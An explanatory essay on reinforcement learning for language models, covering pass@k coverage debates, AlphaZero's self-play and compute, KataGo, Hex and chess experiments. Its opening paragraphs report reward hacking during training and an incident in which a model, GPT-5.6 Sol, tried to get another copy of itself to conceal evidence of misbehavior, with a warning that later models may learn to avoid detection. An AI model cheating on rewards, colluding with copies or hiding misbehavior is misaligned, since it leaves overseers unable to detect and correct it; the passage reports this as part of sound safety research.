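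In Anthropic's study, the researchers instead tried to limit the consequences of cheating. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the instruction largely prevented the wider misbehavior. This method does not improve the quality of the solutions, because the faulty reward remains in place.

Monitoring can catch misbehavior that the reward misses. METR credits OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of models and with not training against the reasoning trace, since penalizing suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it. But in some of the reported incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR warns that a later model that visibly cheats much less may have learned to avoid detection, and that testing before release cannot rule this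 out without deep access to the developer's systems.

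## Whether the training adds abilities or reweights existing ones

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gains from them must have come from abilities the models already had. Researchers disagree about whether accurate rewards do anything more. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions that it already produced occasionally. Others think it can also lead to solutions the base model could not find.

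If training only reweights existing solutions, a trained model's accuracy on one attempt cannot exceed the share of problems the base model solves in a very large number of attempts. Extra RL compute would only bring accuracy closer to that limit, and a developer who wanted to exceed it would have to pay for more pretraining or find a better teacher model. The ceiling in an S-shaped scaling fit would then depend mostly on the base model. Pretraining has a similar role in a mathematical analysis, *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, in which diverse, balanced text gives a model "hidden" abilities that later training can activate.

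### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts on the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

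The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage of the new problems fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Some of this drop may be due to overfitting. The run went through its training set about 29 times at 128 problems per step, and after step 150 accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. But overfitting to this set can't explain the whole pattern, because most of the other comparisons used models that other teams had trained on different problems.

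The trained models also solved few problems that the base models did not. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probabilities on average. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on its own more typical solutions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used two problems and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely step. A single token with a probability of one in a million makes a solution a million times less likely, but it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%.

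Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the model learning only from its own rollouts. Text has so many possible continuations that a rollout far from what pretraining made likely is almost always nonsense and gets no reward, so training keeps rewarding familiar solutions. Distillation avoids this limit because the solutions come from another model. In their test, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

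Even if pretraining sets a limit, these runs stopped far below it. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better training could still improve such a model a great deal without adding new abilities.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves six of them in 30% of its attempts and the other four in 1%. Training raises the rate on the six to 70%. Of the four hard problems, it raises two to 10% and lowers two to zero. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the ten problems gives:

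| Attempts k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 44.0% |
| 16 | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| 64 | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 96.9% | 80.0% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy more than doubles, but the curves cross at about 69 attempts and the trained model never gets past 80%.

If training had left the two lost problems with a 0.01% success rate instead of zero, the table would look much the same, with pass@1024 at 82%. A fall in coverage therefore doesn't show that the model has lost a solution, since the solution may only have become too rare to appear in the samples.

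### Lucky guesses

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer however the model reached it, so a model with enough attempts can score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such as GPQA Diamond, 16 random guesses would include it 99% of the time. If base models guess more widely than trained ones, their apparent lead at large k could be partly luck.

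Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model got right in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Coverage also fell in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the checks covered few problems. Wen and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning as well as the answer, which can change how the two models compare, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues.

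### Evidence that training can add abilities

ProRL (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported that coverage grew. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the gains came on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

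Sun and colleagues ran their own experiment on a single kind of problem that no model could have seen in pretraining. The task comes from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, such as one where the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

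Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every rollout earned zero reward. The team therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. The team then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped, and the finished model solved all of the test puzzles. Researchers call such a late, sudden improvement grokking.

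This is the clearest case of training taking a model from no measured successes to mastery, but the approach doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never produced a fully correct program. Training first on a related family could replace partial credit, but only if that family required similar reasoning. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model well, while equally difficult ones that treated the colors as binary digits did not.

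#### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Their task, as *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes it, has 24 functions that each transform a string of characters. One might rotate the string and another might shift every letter. The model has to apply functions in sequence.

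The idea also works on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models usually became good at individual mathematical skills but failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than training on individual skills improves the combined tasks. Skills may be easier to combine in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a model to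 write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60–70% of some unseen combinations, up from almost none, perhaps because merging two pieces of code doesn't require a new idea. It still solved almost none of the problems in which the motion called for a different approach altogether.

A model also needs a suitable starting point to learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% after 80 million tokens of direct reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on combined examples produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy to about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget.

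### The Berkeley experiments

In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues, at Berkeley, reported both gains and losses in coverage from the same training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 1.6 million rollouts. The team then drew 1,024 answers to every test problem from each model before and after training:

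| Test | Qwen3 pass@1 | Qwen3 pass@1024 | Gemma 3 pass@1 | Gemma 3 pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1% | 97.8 → 96.6% | 81.3 → 82.7% | 94.8 → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5% | 90.0 → 83.3% | 24.4 → 27.8% | 80.0 → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0% | 76.7 → 83.3% | 18.1 → 20.5% | 66.7 → 60.0% |
| CodeContests, programming | 19.7 → 25.8% | 63.1 → 63.7% | 23.3 → 21.2% | 55.7 → 54.9% |
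| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0% | 100.0 → 97.5% | 39.0 → 38.6% | 97.0 → 97.5% |
| BoxNet, planning | 3.8 → 9.9% | 34.0 → 51.0% | 9.1 → 7.3% | 16.0 → 30.0% |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons but rose for both models on BoxNet, a task that involves planning how to move colored boxes to their targets. The untrained models rarely succeeded there, which fits the ProRL result.

The AIME changes are too small to mean much. On AIME 2024, Qwen no longer solved two problems, one that it had previously solved three times in 1,024 attempts and one that it had solved once. On AIME 2025, it solved two new problems, one 24 times and the other once. Zero correct answers in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.29%, at 95% confidence, so another sample could easily reverse three of these four changes.

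The BoxNet gains are larger. On one puzzle, Gemma went from no successes to 749 in 1,024 attempts. In a reversal of the worked example, its average accuracy on BoxNet still fell because it lost more correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve than it gained on 14 it had not solved before.

The training data mattered too. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training set, pass@1024 reached 67% on BoxNet but fell to 60.5% on CodeContests. The base model had solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After the mixed training, every program the model wrote for that problem exceeded the time limit.

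Even when training doesn't increase coverage, it saves inference compute. After mathematics training, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same as the base model's pass@4 of 32.3%. To match the trained model's single attempt, the base model would therefore need about four attempts per problem and a perfect method for choosing among them.

#### Fewer strategies, some of them unseen

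Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after the mathematics training, using 16 responses per problem from each version. A language model described the main strategy of each response and grouped responses with the same strategy. A second model checked the results. Differences in notation or arithmetic did not count as different strategies.

The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 responses. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same problem.

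Those strategies may not be new, because 16 samples easily miss a rare one. If the base model uses a strategy with probability q, all 16 responses miss it with probability (1 − q)^16:

| Base model's use of the strategy | Chance that 16 responses miss it |
|---|---|
| 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 85% |

A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also contain some strategies absent from the first batch. Comparing two such batches would show how much of the 12.7% comes from sampling alone.

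### A model of strategy selection

To explain results that go in both directions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues treat a response as two choices. The model picks a strategy z for problem x, then carries it out. Its chance of success is

R(x) = sum over valid strategies z of π(z | x) × R(x, z),

where π(z | x) is the probability of picking z, and R(x, z) is the chance that z then leads to the right answer.

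Training on one problem also changes the choice of strategy on similar ones. With a single training problem x₁, the new probability on another problem x′ is proportional to

π_old(z | x′) × [π_new(z | x₁) / π_old(z | x₁)]^c,

where c measures how similar the model's internal descriptions of the two problems are.

Suppose the base model chooses algebra on the training problem 20% of the time and tries every case 80% of the time. Only algebra works, and training raises its share to 80%, making algebra four times as likely and trying every case a quarter as likely. On a second problem with c = 1, where the base model chose algebra 30% of the time, the weights become 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for algebra and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 for trying every case, so algebra's share rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.175) ≈ 87%. The chance of picking a valid strategy therefore rises from 30% to 87% if the second problem needs algebra,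 but falls from 70% to 13% if it needs a search through every case.

Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems with success rates near 1/N. It rises when training favors the rare strategies those problems need and falls when it doesn't, so it can change without any new strategy. But because the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, it shows only that reweighting could produce the Berkeley results and can't rule out that new strategies also appeared.

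An experiment with known strategies supports the account. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with disguised numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions that used one method or both, and all the copies scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. The copy with both methods learned which one suited which problem and reached at least 95%.

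The three copies differed only in their worked examples, so changing these before reinforcement learning, which takes little compute, raised the result far more than extra training steps would have. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, although the model got better at carrying out the ones it had when the training problems became harder. They count chaining more steps together as this kind of improvement, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

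### What would separate the two views

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense no solution is ever new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and their argument is about what a base model can do within a practical number of attempts.

Both camps can accept that training with a right-or-wrong reward mostly makes the base model's occasional successes more frequent, and that the model learns nothing from problems on which every rollout fails. They can also accept that training sometimes turns a success rate too low to measure into a high one, especially with partial credit or well-chosen easier problems. This improvement is worthwhile whether or not the ability was already there. In chess, for example, training has made initially unlikely correct moves more probable.

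*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has extended a model's abilities if the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. The Berkeley theory shows that reweighting can have the same effect, so this test isn't decisive. A stricter test would use the base model's success rate to estimate how many correct solutions it would produce in as many attempts as there were training rollouts. If it would produce several, training may simply have selected them, but if it would produce none, training must have built the solution in stages.

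The Manufactoria result doesn't yet pass this test. If 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts each produced no success, the base model's average success rate could still be as high as 0.023%. At that rate, the roughly 346,000 rollouts in the flat stretch before the jump would include about 80 correct programs. Bringing that expected number below one would take about a million failed attempts. Those attempts need only generation, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 8. For answers of equal length, the check would therefore take about three quarters as much arithmetic as the flat stretch.

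A test of whether training adds abilities should use programs or proofs, which are hard to guess, and record how the model solves each problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, record a model's solutions to a game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. They draw each solution as a tree of operations and track which tree shapes the model masters. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and use tree shapes it had not seen in training. Counting how often the base model produces those shapes in a million attempts would show whether training added them or only made them more common.

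## How AlphaZero learned and what it cost

AlphaZero's network started from random parameters, so it had no existing abilities for training to reweight. It acquired all its abilities by playing against itself. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used more than 5,000 processors.

### The training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and computes a policy over the possible moves and a value, which is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With random parameters both are useless. The training loop improves them together:

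1. From the current position, simulate 800 ways the game might continue. This is called Monte Carlo tree search.
2. Play a move, chosen with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that began with it.
3. Continue in this way, with the same network playing both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine the result.
4. Adjust the network so that its policy moves towards the search's preferences and its value towards the actual result.
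5. Play the next games with the adjusted network.

Each simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search averages the value into its estimate for every move on the path. At each point on the path, the simulation takes the move with the highest score. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a common version of the formula:

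score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. The constant c, which Braun sets to 1.5, controls how much the search explores.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 60 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.10. It gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but the 4 simulations that tried B had an average value of 0.20. A's score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/61, or 0.25, and B's is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.50, so the next simulation tries B. If both average values stay the same and no other move gets more simulations, B will have about 530 simulations and A about 235 when the total reaches 800. Training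 then moves the network's probability for B towards 530/800, or about 0.66.

In symbols, Silver and colleagues minimize

(z − v)² − sum over moves a of π(a) × log p(a),

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing. Here z is the result of the game and v the network's forecast, while π(a) is the share of simulations that began with move a and p(a) the network's probability for it. During self-play, the program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves it would otherwise ignore.

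### A target at every move

A game produces only one result, which is a noisy guide to the quality of any particular move. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that this gives the value forecast little data to learn from. The policy has far more, because at every move the search supplies a new target that covers all the legal moves, including those the program did not play. GRPO's shared advantage, by contrast, provides no target for tokens the model did not write.

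These targets help because the search plays much better than the network that guides it. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 3,055 with the network alone and 5,185 with search, according to figures cited in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026). A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of 91%. Training transfers part of the search's advantage to the network, and the better network then makes the search stronger.

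The targets are still approximate. In Braun's chess system, a search with 600 simulations chose the same move as one with 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty right because, as Patel pointed out, an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near one half, so DeepMind didn't have to measure the difficulty of problems or discard those that had become too easy.

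*Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero* found that AlphaZero programs first learned the positions that occurred most often, which come from the early game, even though these are the hardest to model. The programs did not master endings first and work backwards, as one might expect given that endings are closest to the result.

### Hardware, hours and games

DeepMind published two accounts of AlphaZero's training. The 2017 preprint gives game counts for chess, shogi and Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports a much longer run for Go. In both accounts, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) to generate the games. It trained the network on 64 second-generation TPUs in the preprint and 16 in the *Science* paper.

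| | Chess | Shogi | Go, preprint | Go, *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million | |
| Time for 800 simulations | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms | |
| TPU-hours of self-play | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 | 1,560,000 |

Every run made 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions. The *Science* run for Go therefore generated about nine times as much self-play per update as the preprint's. It took 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program, compared with 8 hours in the preprint. The claim that AlphaZero became superhuman at all three games within 24 hours comes from the preprint.

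In the matches reported in *Science*, the trained AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6, and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go. Silver and colleagues also report that repeated training runs reached similar strength.

### Counting the operations

One way to estimate the compute is to multiply the number of processors by their peak speed and the training time. Google designed the first-generation TPU to run trained networks using 8-bit integers, at up to about 92 trillion operations per second. For chess, 5,000 TPUs running at that speed for 32,400 seconds would perform 1.5 × 10²² operations. This is an upper limit, and these integer operations are simpler than the floating-point operations that FLOP figures count.

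The other way is to count what the search did:

operations = games × moves per game × 800 × operations per evaluation.

AlphaZero's network consists mainly of 38 layers, each of which applies 256 filters to 256 inputs over a 3-by-3 area. Each layer has about 590,000 parameters and uses every one of them in one multiplication and one addition at each square. The whole network performs about 45 million operations per square. Evaluating one position takes 2.9 billion operations in chess (64 squares), 3.6 billion in shogi (81 squares) and 16 billion in Go (361 points).

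The average length of a game can be estimated from the thinking time per move, though neither account gives it in its main figures. If each TPU needed 40 milliseconds per move, 5,000 TPUs made about 4 billion moves in nine hours, or 92 per game (46 by each player). The same calculation gives 112 moves for shogi and 146 for Go, and all three lengths are plausible. The Go estimate for the *Science* run assumes that a move still took 200 milliseconds.

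| | Processors × peak speed × time | Counted evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.9 × 10²² |
| Shogi | 2.0 × 10²² | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Go, preprint | 5.6 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Go, *Science* | 5.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |

The two columns are not fully independent, since the game lengths come from the number of processors and the hours. As an outside check, Braun's chess run recorded about 64 searched positions per game, which would lower the chess estimate to about 6.5 × 10²¹. The count is also slightly high because a simulation that reaches the end of a game doesn't need the network. So chess took about 10²² operations and the longer Go run took several times 10²³.

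AlphaZero spent almost all of this compute on self-play, which produced good training targets. The chess updates processed 2.9 billion positions, each requiring about three times as many operations as an evaluation. They took 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, or 0.3% of the compute used for self-play. In reinforcement learning for language models, the update takes about three quarters of the compute.

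### Was AlphaZero cheap?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if its rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, and three times as much if they averaged 12,000. AlphaZero's chess run falls within that range. AlphaZero's Go run, as reported in *Science*, took roughly 20 to 60 times as much arithmetic as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

AlphaZero compares more favorably with R1-Zero in processor time. It evaluated positions from many games together, which suits the hardware, and the estimates above imply that its TPUs ran at 40% to 70% of their peak speed. R1-Zero's processors ran at only 1% to 4%. If AlphaZero ran on DeepSeek's H800s at the same fraction of peak speed as on the TPUs, the chess run would take about 2,800 processor-hours, or $5,500 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The longer Go run would take about 96,000 hours, close to R1-Zero's 101,000.

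AlphaZero trained from scratch, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model that had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. AlphaZero used about a ninth of that amount for Go and less than 1% of it for chess. Its compute was small compared with training a language model from scratch, but not compared with the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

As with R1, the published figures for AlphaZero leave out earlier experiments. AlphaZero reused most of its search settings from AlphaGo Zero, and DeepMind had tuned those settings with an automated search. Wu's comparison in processor-years also understates AlphaZero's main Go run. He puts it at 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to three days on 5,000 TPUs, but the run lasted 13 days, which comes to 178 TPU-years.

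### Cheaper self-play

Wu's program KataGo showed that much of this compute was avoidable. It learned Go from random play in 19 days on about 27 Nvidia V100 processors, or 1.4 processor-years. By then it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 processor-years. Wu also estimated the number of arithmetic operations and again found a reduction of about fifty times. He compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, not with AlphaZero itself.

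To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

| Technique removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55× |
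| Varying the depth of search | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forcing some exploration and removing it from the targets | 1.25× |

The factors multiply to 9.1. Wu thinks this is too low because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

The most valuable technique on the list, predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, works much like a step reward. When a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was to blame, but comparing the prediction with the final board does. The final board also provides the labels, so no human labeling is needed.

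Varying the depth of search from move to move addresses the shortage of game results. KataGo searched a random quarter of its moves with 600 simulations, later 1,000, and the rest with 100, later 200. It trained only on the deeply searched moves, while the quick ones let it finish more games. Braun tried a similar scheme in chess but dropped it because the quick moves took 43% of the search compute without supplying any main policy targets, and chess games are short enough that results were not scarce.

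Braun also trained a component to predict how much search each position needed. This brought the targets closer to those of a deep search with the same average compute, yet the network learned less and ended up 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than in comparable runs. A possible reason is that when a shallow search agrees with a deep one, the network already predicts the answer, so accurate targets for those positions teach it little.

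Braun's chess system used far less compute to train than AlphaZero. It trained for 2.5 days on eight processors and ran about 100 billion simulations, compared with roughly 3 trillion for AlphaZero. Its network was less than a third the size. Training took less than 10²⁰ operations, about a hundredth of AlphaZero's total. The finished program reached 3,251 Elo with 100,000 simulations per move and 1,658 with none, on a scale based on Stockfish 13. Braun did not play it against AlphaZero, so how the two compare in strength for a given amount of compute remains uncertain.

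Developers have used some of this saved compute to train stronger programs. By 2022, training KataGo's later networks had taken over 15,000 V100-days, about thirty times as much as the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

### Training against search in Hex

AlphaZero can play better with more training or a longer search for each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the two trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Training them all took about 500 processor-hours, and the fastest to reach near-perfect play on the 9×9 board took under three hours on one graphics processor.

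Playing strength followed a rough S-curve in each run, as performance does in Khatri and colleagues' runs with language models. On the steep part, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points when the best network was used for each budget. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simpler contest, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Adding a row and column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

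On the 9×9 Hex board, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times more search compute, and this trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. In Ord's estimate for OpenAI's o1, ten times more RL compute replaces only about three times more inference compute. Training was therefore a much better substitute for search in Hex than reinforcement learning is for longer answers in language models. The comparison is loose because Jones's networks started from scratch and the larger budgets went partly into larger networks, so his training compute corresponds to pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

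### Go without search

Liu and Wang asked whether a program could master Go through self-play without any search. Their program, QZero, uses one network to estimate the value of every possible move, and it plays high-valued moves more often. The network's training target for a move is the immediate reward minus the next position's estimated value to the opponent, rather than a search result. The target also accounts for a bonus for varied play, which keeps the program exploring.

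This also gives a target at every move, but it comes from the network's own estimates, which are meaningless at the start. In three attempts, the network began to give the same output for every input and never recovered. The team then used actual game results as targets for an initial period, and all three new attempts succeeded.

QZero trained for five months on seven graphics processors, one of which played the games while the other six updated the network. AlphaZero instead used far more processors for playing (5,000) than for learning (64 or fewer). On an online platform, QZero reached 5 dan, an advanced amateur rank equivalent to about 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. Liu and Wang describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, by which they mean AlphaGo's network without search, rated about 2,200. Top professionals are rated 3,600 to 3,800.

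QZero learned Go from self-play without search. It was well below the best humans when Liu and Wang tested it, but it was still improving. They leave open whether search or direct learning uses compute more efficiently. KataGo's results favor search, since it became superhuman in about 12,300 processor-hours, half as many as QZero used, but it also had faster processors and many other improvements.

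### How the conditions differ for language models

AlphaZero's search relies on an exact simulator. The rules of the game are built into the program, so it can try a move, compute the resulting position and take the move back, hundreds of times per turn. Adding a token to a language model's text also has an exactly predictable result, but the model has no rule for checking whether a new step in an argument is valid. When a language model acts as an agent, some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone to try an alternative.

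Scoring a finished game by the rules also takes almost no compute. Winning is the goal itself, so a program can't raise its reward without playing better against its current opponent. Mathematics problems with known answers come close to this, apart from errors in the checkers, but most writing and advice tasks do not. Even with an exact reward, a program that only plays itself can have gaps in its play, because it may never meet certain strategies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports programs that exploited such gaps in KataGo.

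Board games offer far fewer choices per move than a language model has per token. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 moves in chess, 11,259 in shogi and 362 in Go, then removes the illegal ones. A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, thousands of times per answer. If R1-Zero had run 800 simulations for every token of its rollouts, with an average rollout of 4,000 tokens, generation alone would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 40% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Searching over whole reasoning steps would need fewer simulations, but developers would first have to decide what counts as a step.

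In a two-player game, a learner can play against itself, which gives it an equal opponent that gets harder to beat as it improves. Mathematics problems don't get harder as the learner improves, so developers have to supply new ones or train a system to produce them.

Language models also lack a search that dependably improves on their own choices. AlphaZero's search relies on the network's value forecast, and GRPO omits a value model partly because one is so hard to train for text. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one helps, but it improves only the final answer and gives no target for each token. On-policy distillation gets such targets from a teacher model. AlphaZero's search makes the program its own teacher, but attempts to do the same with language models have had mixed results. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, models that learned from copies of themselves that had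 access to the solution became less accurate.

AlphaZero could start from random parameters because even a game of random moves eventually produces a result. A language model that writes random tokens will practically never solve a mathematics problem, so it needs pretraining before it can learn from rewards. But a single pretrained model can work on many kinds of problem, whereas DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

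## Language models trained on chess

Chess is a useful test of reinforcement learning for language models because AlphaZero showed that a program can learn the game without human examples. An engine such as Stockfish can evaluate every move, and researchers can control how much chess data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning starts. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, language models got better at chess but stayed far below AlphaZero's level, and their progress depended heavily on what they had learned before reinforcement learning.

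### Stalling at 25 to 30%

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 positions from puzzles on the chess website Lichess, each with one best move. The prompt described the board and listed the legal moves, and the model reasoned in English before choosing one.

The team compared two rewards. The binary reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The graded reward was the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by a chess network with 270 million parameters. The network was trained on 15 billion examples labeled by Stockfish and solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles.

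A graded reward provides a training signal even when every rollout is wrong. Suppose four rollouts propose wrong moves with winning probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The binary reward is 0 for all of them, so GRPO gets no training signal. With the graded reward, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the update favors the move with the highest winning probability.

The binary reward failed completely for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama. The graded reward generally did better, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. But every model stalled at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models rated 1800 solve 66.5%.

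Errors in the reward can't explain most of this gap, since the network that computed it was right on 95% of puzzles. To test another possible cause, poor reasoning habits, the team fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote much more thorough analyses but stopped improving at about the same level, and Llama ended up worse than before.

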